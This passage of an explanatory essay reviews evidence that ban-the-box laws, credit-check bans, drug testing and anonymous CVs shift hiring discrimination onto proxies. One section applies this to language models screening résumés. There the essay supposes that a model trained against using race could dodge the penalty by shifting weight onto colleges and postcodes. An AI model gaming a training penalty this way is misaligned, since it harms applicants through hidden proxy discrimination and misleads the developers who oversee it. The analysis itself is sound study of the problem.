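| Member, in the neighbourhood | 35% | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Member, elsewhere | 5% | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Non-member, in the neighbourhood | 15% | 0 | 2.1 |
| Non-member, elsewhere | 45% | 0 | 0.3 |

Suppression has raised the neighbourhood's effect from 0 to 1.8 points, so all of that effect is displacement. The average gap between members and non-members has still fallen, from 3 points to 1.125. Members gain, especially those who live outside the neighbourhood. Non-members in the neighbourhood, who had no penalty before, now lose 2.1 points.

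The share of the gap that survives, 37.5%, is the square of the correlation between group and neighbourhood. In this simple setting, refitting can't widen the gap, but it can preserve all of it if the remaining features identify the group perfectly. Each extra proxy, such as a college or a language, can bring the gap closer to the original 3 points. In this example, suppression increases the neighbourhood's effect but narrows the gap between groups, so an auditor who measured only one of these would conclude either that suppression had made things worse or that it had helped, depending on which they chose.

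Weight shifted to the neighbourhood only because the employer refitted the formula. If the employer had just crossed out $-3a$ and kept the rest of the old formula, every applicant would have scored $2x$. The neighbourhood would have had no effect, and the gap would have disappeared.

### What carries over to language models

Employers adjust when they lose information. Clifford and Shoag found that job postings asked for more education and experience after credit-check bans. A trained language model doesn't adjust in this way. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and those stay the same when an employer deletes a name from a résumé or adds an instruction to the prompt. The model also loses nothing from a bad hire, so it has no incentive to look for a substitute for the missing information. Redacting a name is therefore more like deleting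 a term from a formula than refitting the formula without it. A proxy that already affected the model's decisions will continue to affect them, but the economists' models don't imply that its effect will grow.

Displacement in a language model must happen another way, and there are at least three possibilities. One is that the model infers the missing attribute from the remaining cues. Even with fixed weights, a word's influence depends on the rest of the text. Suppose a model's score is effectively $2x$ minus 3 times the probability that the applicant belongs to the disfavoured group, given everything in the résumé. If the name identifies the applicant's group with certainty, the neighbourhood has no effect. Without the name, the neighbourhood raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7 and lowers the score by 1.8 points. The displacement is the same as in the refitted formula, although the model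 hasn't changed.

When one piece of information is removed, a model may plausibly give more weight to others, because documents in its training data leave out different facts and it learns to predict from whatever a document does contain. Patty and Penn distinguish employers who discriminate by a group they observe from those who discriminate by a group they infer. A model would discriminate in the second way only if it also acted on what it inferred.

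Alignment training can also cause this shift, because it does change the model's weights. Suppose developers penalise a model whenever its score changes with the applicant's name or its explanation mentions race, but the rest of the training still rewards agreement with human judgments that track race, such as past hiring decisions. The model can then avoid the penalty and keep most of the reward by shifting weight from names to colleges and postcodes, as happened when the formula was refitted. A penalty that also covered differences between colleges or postcodes would block the most obvious substitutes, but it would stop the model from using any job-relevant information in them.

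Proxies gain influence this way only when a model is under pressure both to match past decisions and to avoid using race. The risk is probably greatest when an employer further trains a general-purpose model on its own hiring decisions and adds a rule against using race. Because this training changes the model's weights, proxies can gain influence even in résumés that never stated the applicant's race.

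Sun and colleagues' hypothesis about aligned models suggests how a safeguard that responds only to explicit mentions of race could produce displacement without substitution. For example, a model might have a negative association with Howard that lowers an applicant's score by 3 points, and a learned caution about bias that reduces the penalty to 1 point when the text makes race obvious. Deleting the name and other clear signs of race switches off the caution, so the penalty rises to 3 points. The model doesn't need to infer that the applicant is Black, and no training has moved weight onto the college.

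Under this account, an instruction to ignore race could work better than redaction, because mentioning race may trigger the caution. The inference route gives less reason to expect this, because a model might follow the instruction by disregarding the name but still infer race from the postcode. The postcode may then gain influence, as it would under redaction.

Several of these routes could operate in the same model and have opposite effects. Suppose a model favours applicants it recognises as Black but also associates Howard with low prestige. Deleting the name could raise the value of a Howard degree, because the model would rely more on the degree to infer race, but it could also lower that value by disabling the safeguard. If an audit found no change in the effect of the degree, it would be unclear whether neither route was operating or the two had cancelled out.

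## Ban-the-box laws and callbacks for Black applicants

Ban-the-box laws allow a fairly direct test of the economists' theory because they take effect on a known date. The laws remove the question about criminal convictions (the "box") from application forms, and usually keep the subject out of the first interview too. Agan and Starr explain that employers in New Jersey can check records any time after that interview, while those in New York City must wait until they have made a provisional offer. Supporters hope that a manager who has met an applicant will find it harder to reject them over an old conviction.

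Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025) call the part of these laws that delays questions about criminal records a "screening ban". Many of the laws also contain a "use prohibition", which stops employers from withdrawing an offer over a record that has too little to do with the job. The New Jersey and New York City laws changed only the point at which employers could ask, because New Jersey's law has no use prohibition and New York had long required employers to consider whether a conviction was relevant to the job.

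*Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) cites a 2021 count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some version of the rule. Most of the early laws applied only to public employers. The New Jersey and New York City laws that took effect in 2015 also covered private companies, so researchers could study their effect on ordinary low-wage hiring.

### A field experiment before and after the laws

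Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious men aged 21 or 22 to fast-food restaurants, shops and similar employers. In New Jersey, they applied in the month before its ban-the-box law took effect and two to three months after, and in New York City, they applied in the summer before its law and the winter after. They aimed to send each store two applications before the law and two after, one from a Black applicant and one from a White applicant each time.

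Only the names indicated race. Agan and Starr chose them from New Jersey birth records, with first names such as Jamal and Terrell on one list and Cody and Scott on the other. Among people whose first name and surname were both on the Black list, 97% were Black, and 92% of those with both names on the White list were White. A program randomly gave half the applicants a conviction for a minor, nonviolent felony, such as theft or drug possession. It also randomly assigned two other details that an employer might connect with a criminal record: a GED (a high-school equivalency certificate) instead of a diploma, and a one-year gap in employment.

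Many companies had never asked about records, and they serve as a comparison group. About 37% of the application forms in the first period had the question, and fewer than 4% had it in the second. If $G$ is the White callback rate minus the Black one, the estimated effect of the laws is

$$\left(G^{\text{removed}}_{\text{after}} - G^{\text{removed}}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(G^{\text{other}}_{\text{after}} - G^{\text{other}}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

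Subtracting the second bracket removes any change in the racial gap that would have happened anyway, such as a seasonal one. In the 2016 working paper, the gap grew from 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points at companies that removed the question and shrank from 2.7 to 2.2 points at the others. The estimated effect is therefore 3.2 + 0.5 = 3.7 points.

*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018) reports that at companies that had asked about criminal records, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before ban-the-box laws and 43% more afterwards. The 43% is a gap of 4.4 percentage points on a Black callback rate of 10.4% at those companies after they removed the question. The study's working paper had the same finding but gave 45% instead of 43%, because it used a regression that also drew on other companies and estimated the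 gap at 4.7 points.

These percentages look large partly because callbacks were rare, and they are also somewhat uncertain. Autor's lecture slides, *Crime, policy, and prejudice* (2025), reproduce the journal's main estimates, which range from 3.5 to 4.0 percentage points with standard errors of about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for a typical estimate runs from about zero to about 8 points, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

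The design rules out many other explanations. Random assignment made the Black and White applicants equivalent. The two places had before-and-after periods in nearly opposite seasons but gave similar relative results, although each result is imprecise on its own. Companies chose whether to ask about records, so those that asked may have differed from those that didn't. But chains usually set their application forms nationally, while local managers decide whom to call, so the form is less likely to have reflected the attitudes of the people making callbacks.

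Even before the laws, the racial gap in callbacks was larger at companies that didn't ask about criminal records. They called back 12.5% of White applicants and 9.4% of Black applicants, compared with 11.1% and 10.9% at companies that asked.

### Who lost and who gained

The callback rates below come from the journal version and cover the companies that removed the criminal-record question. Once the laws took effect, these employers could no longer tell which applicants had a record, so each race has a single rate for that period.

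| Applicant | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no record | 13.4% | 10.3% | −3.1 |
| Black, with a record | 8.0% | 10.3% | +2.3 |
| White, no record | 14.1% | 14.8% | +0.7 |
| White, with a record | 8.7% | 14.8% | +6.1 |

Callback rates also rose by 1.3 points at companies that the laws didn't affect. In their working paper, which used a slightly larger sample, Agan and Starr subtracted that rise. After this adjustment, the callback rate for Black applicants fell by 3.0 points for those without records and rose by 1.3 points for those with records. The rate for white applicants rose by 4.9 points for those with records and barely changed for those without.

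The gap widened because White applicants gained callbacks and Black applicants lost them. Agan and Starr compared each race's callback rate with the trend for the same race at unaffected companies. Relative to that trend, the Black rate fell by about two percentage points and the White rate rose by about two. The harm to Black applicants, measured by the fall in their own callback rate, is therefore about half the change in the gap.

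The gains and losses also help distinguish between explanations. Agan and Starr consider employers who reject all Black applicants out of prejudice and also reject anyone with a record. Removing the question would help White applicants with records there and leave Black applicants where they were. The racial gap would grow because these employers assumed that White applicants were unlikely to have records, not because they assumed that Black applicants were likely to. But this explanation can't account for the callbacks that Black applicants without records lost, so that loss is the most specific evidence of statistical discrimination against Black applicants. The estimate of the loss is less certain than the change in the overall gap because Agan and Starr calculated it from simple averages. They say that a proper regression for each subgroup would need an enormous sample.

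Half the applicants in the experiment had records, which is not true of real applicants. Agan and Starr therefore applied their adjusted figures to men in a national survey who were about 25 and had no college degree. In that survey, 29.4% of Black men and 24.7% of White men reported a conviction. With those shares, the overall callback rate would fall by 1.7 points for Black men and rise by 1.1 points for White men. The calculation assumes that employers can recognise every applicant's race from the application, though only about half of real applicants have racially distinctive names. But real applications also contain clues the experiment left out, such as a school or an address in a mostly Black area.

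### Did employers guess accurately?

The same figures suggest that employers may have greatly overestimated the racial gap in criminal records. If an employer's willingness to call falls steadily as the chance of a record rises, the adjusted figures imply that employers who couldn't see records called Black applicants about as often as they would have called a group in which 70% had records. They treated White applicants like a group in which 2% had records. The survey's rates were much closer, at 29.4% and 24.7%.

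This calculation is rough, and an employer with accurate beliefs could still produce a large gap by using a strict cut-off, as in the earlier example of the 25% limit. But such an employer should have paid even more attention to education. In the survey, 43% of young men with a GED had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18% of those with a high-school diploma. Using the GED would also have been legal, unlike using race. Agan and Starr found no significant increase in the weight employers placed on the GED.

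That test alone is inconclusive. The journal's estimates for the GED are near zero, but their standard errors are around 2 points, so they don't exclude an effect as large as the one for race. The callback rates across the whole sample are more persuasive. Most of the companies in the experiment never saw criminal records, yet employers called back 11.7% of applicants with a GED and 11.8% of those with a diploma.

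The survey is also limited because it is fairly small, relies on self-reports, and counts all convictions, while employers mostly ask about felonies. The racial difference in felony convictions is much wider in the whole US population (25% against 6%), so the true difference among comparable applicants could be larger than five points. Even so, Agan and Starr concluded in the journal version that employers were probably relying on "exaggerated impressions" of racial differences. In later work, they found that employers in neighbourhoods with more White residents discriminated more heavily in favour of White applicants. They wrote that one apparent reason is that employers in less Black neighbourhoods are more likely to stereotype Black applicants as criminal.

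A ban's effect depends partly on how accurate these beliefs are, because employers can still pay for a background check. Autor models an employer who can hire from one group without checking, check that group's applicants until one is found to have no record, or hire from another group in which nobody has a record. If a share $\lambda$ of the first group has records and each check costs $c$, finding one person without a record costs $c/(1-\lambda)$ on average.

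Suppose a worker without a record is worth 10 to the employer, one with a record is worth 2, and one from the other group is worth 6. Screening an applicant costs 1 with the box and 1.5 without it. The table shows the expected value of a hire from the first group.

| Share believed to have records | Hire unchecked | Screen with the box | Check later | Effect of removing the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
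| 20% | 8.4 | 8.8 | 8.1 | The employer stops checking and hires people with records |
| 30% | 7.6 | 8.6 | 7.9 | The employer still checks, at a higher cost |
| 70% | 4.4 | 6.7 | 5.0 | The employer hires only from the other group |

If the true share is 30%, an employer who knows this keeps hiring Black applicants without records, while one who believes the share is 70% stops. The harm in this example comes from the mistaken belief combined with the ban, so correcting employers' beliefs could prevent it without bringing the question back. If employers' beliefs were accurate and the harm still occurred, better statistics about each group wouldn't help, and policymakers would need to change employers' incentives or enforce discrimination law more effectively.

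The law professor Zatz defends the laws in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part I*, arguing that the blame belongs with employers who stereotype rather than with the laws. Zatz also thinks critics use the wrong definition of racial equality and, in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part III*, argues that they ignore how harms accumulate. These arguments are about responsibility and fairness, and they would hold even if Agan and Starr's results were exactly right.

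### Effects on employment

The evidence on employment is more divided than the evidence on callbacks. *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?* (Doleac and Hansen, 2016) used 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of US households, to study men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, a group likely to include many people with recent convictions. It compared changes in employment in places that adopted a ban-the-box law with changes over the same period in places that didn't.

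They estimated that the laws reduced employment by 3.4 percentage points (5.1%) among these Black men and by 2.3 points (2.9%) among Hispanic men, though the estimate for Hispanic men was only marginally significant. The losses were largest among men with neither a diploma nor a GED. According to EconoFact, a site where economists summarise research, the effect on Black men grew over time.

Several details fit the idea that employers were avoiding groups they associated with crime. Black men's employment fell everywhere except the South, where Black people make up more of the population and would be harder for employers to avoid. The losses were greater when unemployment was high and employers had more applicants to choose from. Older Black men without degrees and highly educated Black women gained jobs, as one would expect if employers switched to people they thought less likely to have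 records. But Doleac and Hansen note that some of these women may have started working because their partners couldn't find jobs.

Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, cast doubt on the main estimate. They corrected errors in the list of laws and repeated the analysis. The estimates from the Current Population Survey barely changed, but they found no detectable effect in the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample. The difference between the two surveys' estimates was statistically significant, and they found that differences in sample make-up, survey weights and survey frequency explained little of it. The original result can therefore be reproduced in one survey, but not in the one with more power to detect an effect of that size.

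Kaestner and Wang also used the Current Population Survey but extended the period to 2019. For 2004 to 2014 they found the same 3.4-point fall, with a standard error of 1.9. For 2014 to 2019, when many more laws covered private employers, they estimated a rise of 2.5 points, and for the whole period a fall of 2.1 points. Neither of the last two estimates was statistically significant. The whole-period estimate is too imprecise to exclude Doleac and Hansen's figure, but the estimate for the later years does exclude it. Unemployment was lower in those years, so employers may have been less able to turn whole groups away, but Kaestner and Wang think it more likely that the earlier result was spurious.

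Their main reason is that the fall before 2014 came largely from laws covering only state government jobs. In places with these laws, young Black men's employment appeared to drop by about 10 points, although only about 2% of the men in the sample worked for a state government. The drop also disappeared in areas with many state employees, where the laws should have had the largest effect.

Kaestner and Wang also tested their method on disability, which a hiring law should hardly affect. They found statistically significant "effects" in 10 of 45 estimates, when chance alone would produce two or three. One was a 5.3-point rise in disability among young Black men in places with the same state-only laws, between 2004 and 2014. This rise suggests that the survey happened to reach a different mix of Black men in those places after the laws, which could also explain the apparent fall in employment.

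Shoag and Veuger reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Doleac and Hansen. They used high-crime neighbourhoods as a stand-in for people with records and found a 3.5% rise in employment there, according to Kaestner and Wang. Doleac and Hansen object that an early version of the study compared these neighbourhoods with low-crime ones, where the laws may have hurt Black men without records. The gap could then shrink because people in low-crime neighbourhoods lost jobs. Kaestner and Wang argue that a 3.5% rise looks implausibly large because so few residents of high-crime areas have records.

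Other researchers have followed people known to have records to test whether the laws help the people they are meant to help. According to Kaestner and Wang, Craigie found that the laws made young adults with convictions about four percentage points more likely to hold a public-sector job, an increase of roughly 60%, with no sign of losses in other work. Rose studied people in Seattle who had been in prison or under state supervision and found no meaningful effect of a law that covered all employers. Jackson and Zhao found that employment fell by two to three percentage points among people with records after a reform in Massachusetts, but their data suggest that the groups they compared already had different employment trends. Rose's study is also limited because it compares Seattle with only a few other cities.

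The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for these laws, cites local hiring figures in a fact sheet that Autor reproduces. For example, the number of people with criminal records hired by Durham County, North Carolina, rose from 35 to 97 in the two years after the county adopted its policy. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the rise the policy caused.

These studies of people with records are consistent with Agan and Starr, because a law can help people with convictions and still lead employers to discriminate more by race. Their experiment found that both Black and white applicants with records received more callbacks after the laws took effect.

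### Why callbacks and jobs can disagree

Callback rates don't fully show the laws' effects, partly because employers can still run background checks later. An applicant with a record may get an interview because of the law and then be rejected after the check, so some of the extra callbacks don't lead to jobs. An applicant without a record who never gets a callback has no later chance to show that employer a clean record. The laws could do more harm than callback rates suggest if employers reject most people with records after the check, or more good if meeting applicants changes managers' minds, as supporters hope.

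The studies also cover different laws. Agan and Starr studied private employers newly required to remove the question. Between 2004 and 2014, most laws applied only to public employers, and only about 5% of young men worked for state or local governments. If Doleac and Hansen's 3.4-point fall in employment had come entirely from state and local government jobs, about two-thirds of those jobs would have been lost. Kaestner and Wang found no meaningful change in young Black men's public employment, so a real effect of that size would have to come mainly from private employers that the laws didn't cover. Some of them may have followed the public sector's example, but national chains that dropped the question often did so everywhere, a change that comparisons between places with and without a local law would miss.

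Even where a law covers private companies, many don't have to change their application forms. In Agan and Starr's experiment, nearly two-thirds of the forms had no box to begin with. Across all the companies, the racial gap in callbacks grew only from 2.1 to 2.8 percentage points, and a Black applicant rejected by one company could still find work at another. Kaestner and Wang also cite a survey in the Minneapolis–St Paul area, where 21% of businesses still had the question on their forms in 2016 despite a ban.

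Small effects are even harder to find in survey data. The Current Population Survey doesn't record convictions, so an employment rate for young Black men combines men a law may help with men it may hurt. Researchers often know only which metropolitan area a person lives in, and a law may cover just part of it. Kaestner and Wang warn that these problems bias estimates towards zero and that their own analysis could miss small effects. Discrimination in callbacks could therefore increase without a visible change in employment.

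### What the laws show about displacement

Here, the hidden attribute is the criminal record and the proxy is race. At the companies that removed the question, the effect of race on callbacks rose from 0.8 percentage points when employers could see records to 4.4 when they couldn't. After allowing for changes at other companies, displacement was about 4 points. This figure comes from a single experiment on young men applying for entry-level work in two places. But it is strong evidence that hiding information can cause displacement, because Agan and Starr measured the effect of race at the same companies with and without the information, a comparison that most studies of bias after redaction lack.

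Before ban-the-box laws, having a criminal record lowered an applicant's callback rate by about 5 percentage points. After the laws took effect, the gap in callback rates between White and Black applicants was about 4 points wider than before. Black applicants with records still benefited overall, while Black applicants without records were most clearly harmed.

The employment studies don't show whether this displacement reduced Black men's employment. Doleac and Hansen's estimate is the main evidence that it did, but it depends on the choice of survey and years. The later null results don't prove that employers stopped guessing who had a criminal record, since none of those studies observed how employers treated individual applicants.

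Employers also seem to have shifted weight to race rather than to the GED, although the GED was the better predictor of a conviction. How well a proxy predicts the hidden fact is therefore a poor guide to how much decision-makers will use it, because they may act on a stereotype instead. A language model could have learned the same stereotype from its training text. Researchers could run the same test on a model by hiding convictions, leaving the names in place, and measuring whether the racial gap grows.

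## Bans on credit checks, and the spread of drug tests

A ban on credit checks prevents employers from ever seeing an applicant's credit report, whereas ban-the-box laws usually just delay a question. Clifford and Shoag date the first such ban to 2007, in Washington State, and *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* counts eleven states with one by November 2018. Lawmakers worried that people with bad credit couldn't get the jobs they needed to repair it. Campaigners added that the checks shut out minority applicants, whose credit is worse on average.

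Nearly all the bans exempt banks, and many exempt police work, management and jobs that involve handling money. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, calculate that the share of unemployed people whose last job was exempt ranged from 13% in Nevada to 41% in Maryland. Demos, a campaigning think tank, found no successful legal action under any of the laws. Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, gave Clifford and Shoag its counts of employers' requests for credit reports, which fell by only 7 to 11% after a ban. The counts are noisy and include exempt employers, but they suggest that many employers kept seeing credit reports, which makes large estimates of the bans' effects somewhat suspect.

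### Slower hiring of Black job seekers

Bartik and Nelson compared workers covered by the bans with workers in other places, periods and jobs. According to the abstract of an early draft, reprinted in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, they used state unemployment insurance records and the Current Population Survey, which interviews the same people several times. In the published version, they estimate that the bans lowered Black job seekers' job-finding rate by 3 percentage points and that involuntary separations, such as layoffs and firings, rose by 4 points among Black new hires.

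The separations help to explain the slower hiring. Black workers hired after the bans lost their jobs more often, which fits Bartik and Nelson's view that employers were choosing with poorer information. If employers had only set a higher bar for Black applicants, those hired should have suited the job better and lost it less often. In the earlier invented example with noisy interviews, deleting the credit report lowers the average ability of the Black applicants who are hired from 1.35 to 1.16 points above the mean. Separations would also rise if employers became quicker to dismiss Black workers, but that change would have had to coincide with the bans.

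Credit reports can be weak predictors for all applicants and still be among the better evidence an employer has about Black applicants. But they do have to predict something, and Friedberg and colleagues cite several studies that found little correlation between credit history and job performance. They suggest that reports might instead predict costly but rare events such as embezzlement. That could explain why employers want the reports, but rare events could hardly account for a 4-point rise in separations. Bartik and Nelson's account is therefore weakest on how much an employer can learn about an ordinary worker from a credit report.

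### More demand for degrees and experience

Clifford and Shoag, joined by Joshua Ballance for a later version of their paper, couldn't link individuals' credit scores to their jobs, so they compared neighbourhoods. They classed a census tract as low-scoring if its residents' average score was below 620, the usual cutoff for subprime credit. They then asked whether low-scoring tracts in states with bans gained jobs relative to other tracts in the same state and to low-scoring tracts in other states.

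Employment among residents of these tracts rose by 3.7 to 7.5%, depending on the method. The March 2016 draft by Clifford and Shoag had put the gain at 1.9 to 3.3%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They also randomly assigned imaginary bans to states without real ones, 50 times. Between 6 and 8% of those runs produced an estimate larger than the one for the real bans, so the result just misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

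A second test, based on commuting, gives stronger evidence. Connecticut banned credit checks and Massachusetts didn't. If the ban matters, people in a Massachusetts border town with low credit scores should become more likely to work in Connecticut than people in a nearby town with higher scores. Across all such border areas, this cross-border employment rose by 4.5 to 7.6%. A general boom in poor neighbourhoods would not produce that pattern. As expected, the gains were largest in the public sector, and there were none in finance, which most of the laws exempt.

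Compared with tracts where credit scores averaged above 670, those averaging below 620 gained employment, while those between 630 and 650 lost the most. Total employment didn't change. Clifford and Shoag conclude that the bans moved jobs from people with fair-to-poor credit to people with very poor credit.

They then examined 74 million online job advertisements to see what employers asked for instead. In low-scoring cities, the share of advertisements requiring a college degree rose by about 5 percentage points (22%) after a ban, and the average experience required rose by about three months (26%). This is direct evidence that employers substituted other signals for credit checks. Employers in Agan and Starr's experiment gave more weight to race when they could no longer see criminal records, whereas employers here gave more weight to job-relevant signals that also correlate with race.

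The mix of advertised jobs could have changed too. *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans* (Cortés, Glover and Tasci, 2017) first estimated that job vacancies fell by 9.5 to 12.4% after the bans. The published version, *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, gives 5.5%, based on comparing occupations covered by a ban with exempt occupations in the same county and with the same occupations nationwide. The fall was larger in jobs that employ people without college degrees. If advertisements for those jobs disappear, the share of advertisements asking for a degree rises even when no employer changes its requirements.

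A rough calculation suggests that this explains only a small part of the shift. Clifford and Shoag's figures imply that about 23% of advertisements required a degree before the bans. If the number of advertisements not requiring a degree had fallen by 5.5% and the number requiring one had stayed constant, the share requiring a degree would have risen to 24%, which is one percentage point of the five-point rise. Cortés and colleagues found another sign of substitution in the vacancy data. Moves directly from one job to another became more common in the affected industries, as one would expect if employers treated a current job as evidence of ability.

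Replacing credit checks with degree requirements can hurt Black applicants even though both screens are formally neutral. Suppose that 50% of Black applicants and 70% of White applicants have acceptable credit, while 20% and 35% have degrees. With equal numbers of applicants, a credit screen passes 71 Black applicants for every 100 White ones, and a degree screen passes 57. Clifford and Shoag found a similar pattern across neighbourhoods, where tracts with larger Black populations had fewer graduates relative to residents with credit scores above 620. They also found that Black workers' employment rate fell by about one percentage point relative to other workers in the same state. The neighbourhood averages make it plausible that degree requirements caused this fall, but they can't show that they did.

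### Faster hiring of people in financial trouble

Friedberg and colleagues studied the people the bans were supposed to help. They used a federal survey that followed 42,030 households from 2008 to 2013 and asked whether the household had recently failed to meet its essential expenses. Among the unemployed, 27% said yes. A yes is a reasonable stand-in for bad credit, since in another survey 57% of people who found it very difficult to cover their expenses reported a subprime score, compared with 19% of everyone else.

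After a ban, these distressed job seekers found work at a rate about 28% higher than before, relative to distressed job seekers in other states. Friedberg and colleagues, whose 2017 draft put the increase at 25%, calculate that the final estimate amounts to finding a job about seven weeks sooner and earning an extra $3,700. Before the bans, 21.5% of distressed job seekers in these states found work within three months, compared with 27.2% of others, so the increase was enough to close the gap. Only people whose last job was in a covered occupation benefited, which suggests that the bans caused the change. Distressed new hires also kept their jobs longer.

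The estimated effect on everyone else was close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out small losses. When Friedberg and colleagues restricted the comparison to people who resembled financially distressed people in education, wages and other respects, the estimate turned negative but was far from statistically significant. This group would have the most to lose if employers could no longer tell them apart from applicants with bad credit.

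Research on bankruptcy gives some reason for doubt. Credit bureaus delete a bankruptcy from a person's report after seven or ten years, and *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2016) found, with a precise estimate, that the deletion had no effect on employment or earnings. But the deletion leaves recent missed payments and debts in collection on the report, which employers say they care more about and which a ban would also hide. Dobbie and colleagues also studied the first four state bans and found no significant effect on annual employment among people who had been bankrupt. Friedberg and colleagues reproduced that result and suggest that annual data may be too coarse to show people finding jobs some weeks earlier.

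### How the four findings fit together

| Study | Who or what it measures | Estimated effect of a ban | What it can't observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartik and Nelson | Black job seekers | Job-finding rate down 3 points | Which of them had bad credit |
| Clifford and Shoag | Residents of low-scoring neighbourhoods | Employment up 3.7–7.5% | Which residents got the jobs |
| Friedberg and colleagues | Job seekers in financial trouble | Job-finding rate up about 28% | Effects by race, for lack of Black respondents |
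| Cortés and colleagues | Vacancies in covered occupations | Down 5.5% relative to exempt ones | Who got hired |

The first and third findings can both be true. Black job seekers are more likely than others to be in financial trouble, but most aren't, and those who aren't could lose from a ban. In Friedberg and colleagues' sample, Black people account for 17% of the distressed unemployment spells and 12% of the rest, which implies that a little over a third of Black job seekers were distressed.

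The gains may also have gone mainly to distressed job seekers who weren't Black. If distressed Black job seekers had gained nothing, the others would have had to gain about 34% to produce the 28% average. Agan and Starr found a similar imbalance among applicants with criminal records, where White applicants gained far more callbacks than Black applicants. Friedberg and colleagues can't test whether this happened in their study, because their estimate for Black job seekers is compatible with a large gain or a large loss, and it changes greatly when they leave out California.

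The same reasoning applies to job separations, which rose among Black new hires and fell among financially distressed ones. Employers may have become worse at choosing among Black applicants, while distressed applicants of other races may have got steadier jobs than they could before.

Total employment could have stayed the same even though vacancies fell. The 5.5% fall is relative to exempt jobs, so part of it could reflect more advertising for those jobs. Unemployment was also high when most of the bans began, and an employer with dozens of applicants per vacancy can fill its jobs with fewer advertisements. Any gains for financially distressed people would be too small to show up in national totals. Friedberg and colleagues estimate that a 28% higher job-finding rate would eventually raise this group's employment by about 2 percentage points. The group makes up 18% of the labour force,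 so total employment would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points even if nobody else lost a job.

### When employers gain information

Drug testing is the reverse case, because it gave employers new information about applicants. Among US workplaces with at least 50 employees, the share that tested for drugs rose from 16% in 1988 to 48% in 1993. *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment* (Wozniak, 2014) argues that testing could help Black applicants by letting those who don't use drugs prove it, although many people assumed it would hurt Black workers. In surveys from 1990 to 2006, 13% of White people and 12% of Black people reported using drugs in the past month. Yet hiring managers in another survey believed that Black applicants were more likely to fail a drug test.

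Suppose an employer values a worker who doesn't use drugs at 10 and one who does at 0, and believes that 30% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants use drugs. Without a test, the employer values a Black applicant at 7 and an equally skilled White applicant at 8. With an accurate test, it values either applicant at 10 if they pass. The test removes the difference between them whether or not the employer's belief is true.

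Wozniak tested the idea by comparing how each group's jobs and wages changed after a state passed a law on drug testing, using Current Population Survey data from 1980 to 2010. Fourteen states passed laws that encouraged testing, for example through insurance rebates, and seven passed laws that restricted it. The survey doesn't record whether an employer tests for drugs, so Wozniak counted jobs in industries where testing was common (such as manufacturing, transport and government), jobs at companies with more than 500 employees, and jobs with health or pension benefits.

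Black men with no education beyond high school gained the most. Laws that encouraged testing raised their employment in each of these three kinds of job by about 4 percentage points, or 7 to 10%, and their wages by 3.3%. Their employment in these jobs was 9 to 13 points, or roughly 30%, higher than that of the same group in states that restricted testing, and their wages were about 13% higher. No group's overall employment rate changed, so the benefit came from moving into better jobs.

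Women's employment in the same kinds of job fell by about 1.5 points in states that encouraged testing. Wozniak suggests that employers without drug tests had been hiring White women in place of Black applicants. Adding information about applicants can therefore shift jobs between groups, as removing it can.

The comparison with restrictive states is the weaker of the two, because few Black people live in those states and it is unclear whether the restrictions reduced testing. Wozniak also can't tell whether the tests corrected false beliefs about Black applicants or supplied information that employers already had about White ones. As with ban-the-box laws, better statistics would help only if the problem was false beliefs.

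More information about applicants doesn't always change the racial mix of hires. Wozniak cites a study by Autor and Scarborough, as do Friedberg and colleagues. It examined a company that introduced a job test on which minority applicants scored lower. The workers hired with the test were more productive, but the racial mix stayed the same. Autor and Scarborough concluded that managers' judgments of the groups had already matched the test results.

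Group averages are thus a poor guide to who is hurt when employers gain or lose a piece of information. That depends on what employers can still see and how well it predicts performance in each group. When a degree requirement replaces a credit check, an applicant with good credit but no degree does worse, while a graduate with unpaid debts does better.

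## Anonymous job applications and race-blind statistical models

Unlike the laws on criminal records and credit reports, anonymous job applications hide the group label itself, so they are the closest human equivalent to redacting a résumé before a language model reads it. Someone other than the employer removes the name, address, age and similar details, and the employer uses what remains to decide whom to interview. The anonymity ends when the employer meets those applicants.

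Trials of anonymous job applications in Europe had opposite results. In the city administrations of Gothenburg and Helsinki, applicants with foreign backgrounds got more interviews. In the French trial, which had the strongest design, minority applicants got fewer than half as many interviews as before.

### The French trial

In 2006, after riots in the suburbs of Paris and other cities, France passed a law requiring firms with more than 50 employees to recruit from anonymous CVs. The government never issued the regulations needed to enforce it. Instead, the public employment service, Pôle Emploi, ran a voluntary trial in eight départements from November 2009 to November 2010.

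*Evaluation de l’impact du CV anonyme* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2011) describes an experiment in which an adviser at Pôle Emploi selected suitable candidates for a job before a lottery decided whether the firm received their CVs with or without personal details. Advisers therefore couldn't pick different people for the anonymous jobs. If a firm wanted to see an anonymous candidate, Pôle Emploi arranged the appointment, so the name stayed hidden until the interview.

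J-PAL, the research network that helped to run the trial, reports in *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* that about 1,000 firms took part, 62% of those invited. The researchers tracked 1,268 candidates and classed as minority anyone who was born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood. The anonymous CVs left out the address as well as the name, which removed both the label and one of its strongest proxies.

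| Chance of an interview or a job | CV with name | Anonymous CV |
|---|---|---|
| Interview, minority candidates | 1 in 10 | 1 in 22 |
| Interview, other candidates | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6 |
| Interview with a male recruiter, women | 1 in 27 | 1 in 6 |
| Interview with a male recruiter, men | 1 in 5 | 1 in 13 |
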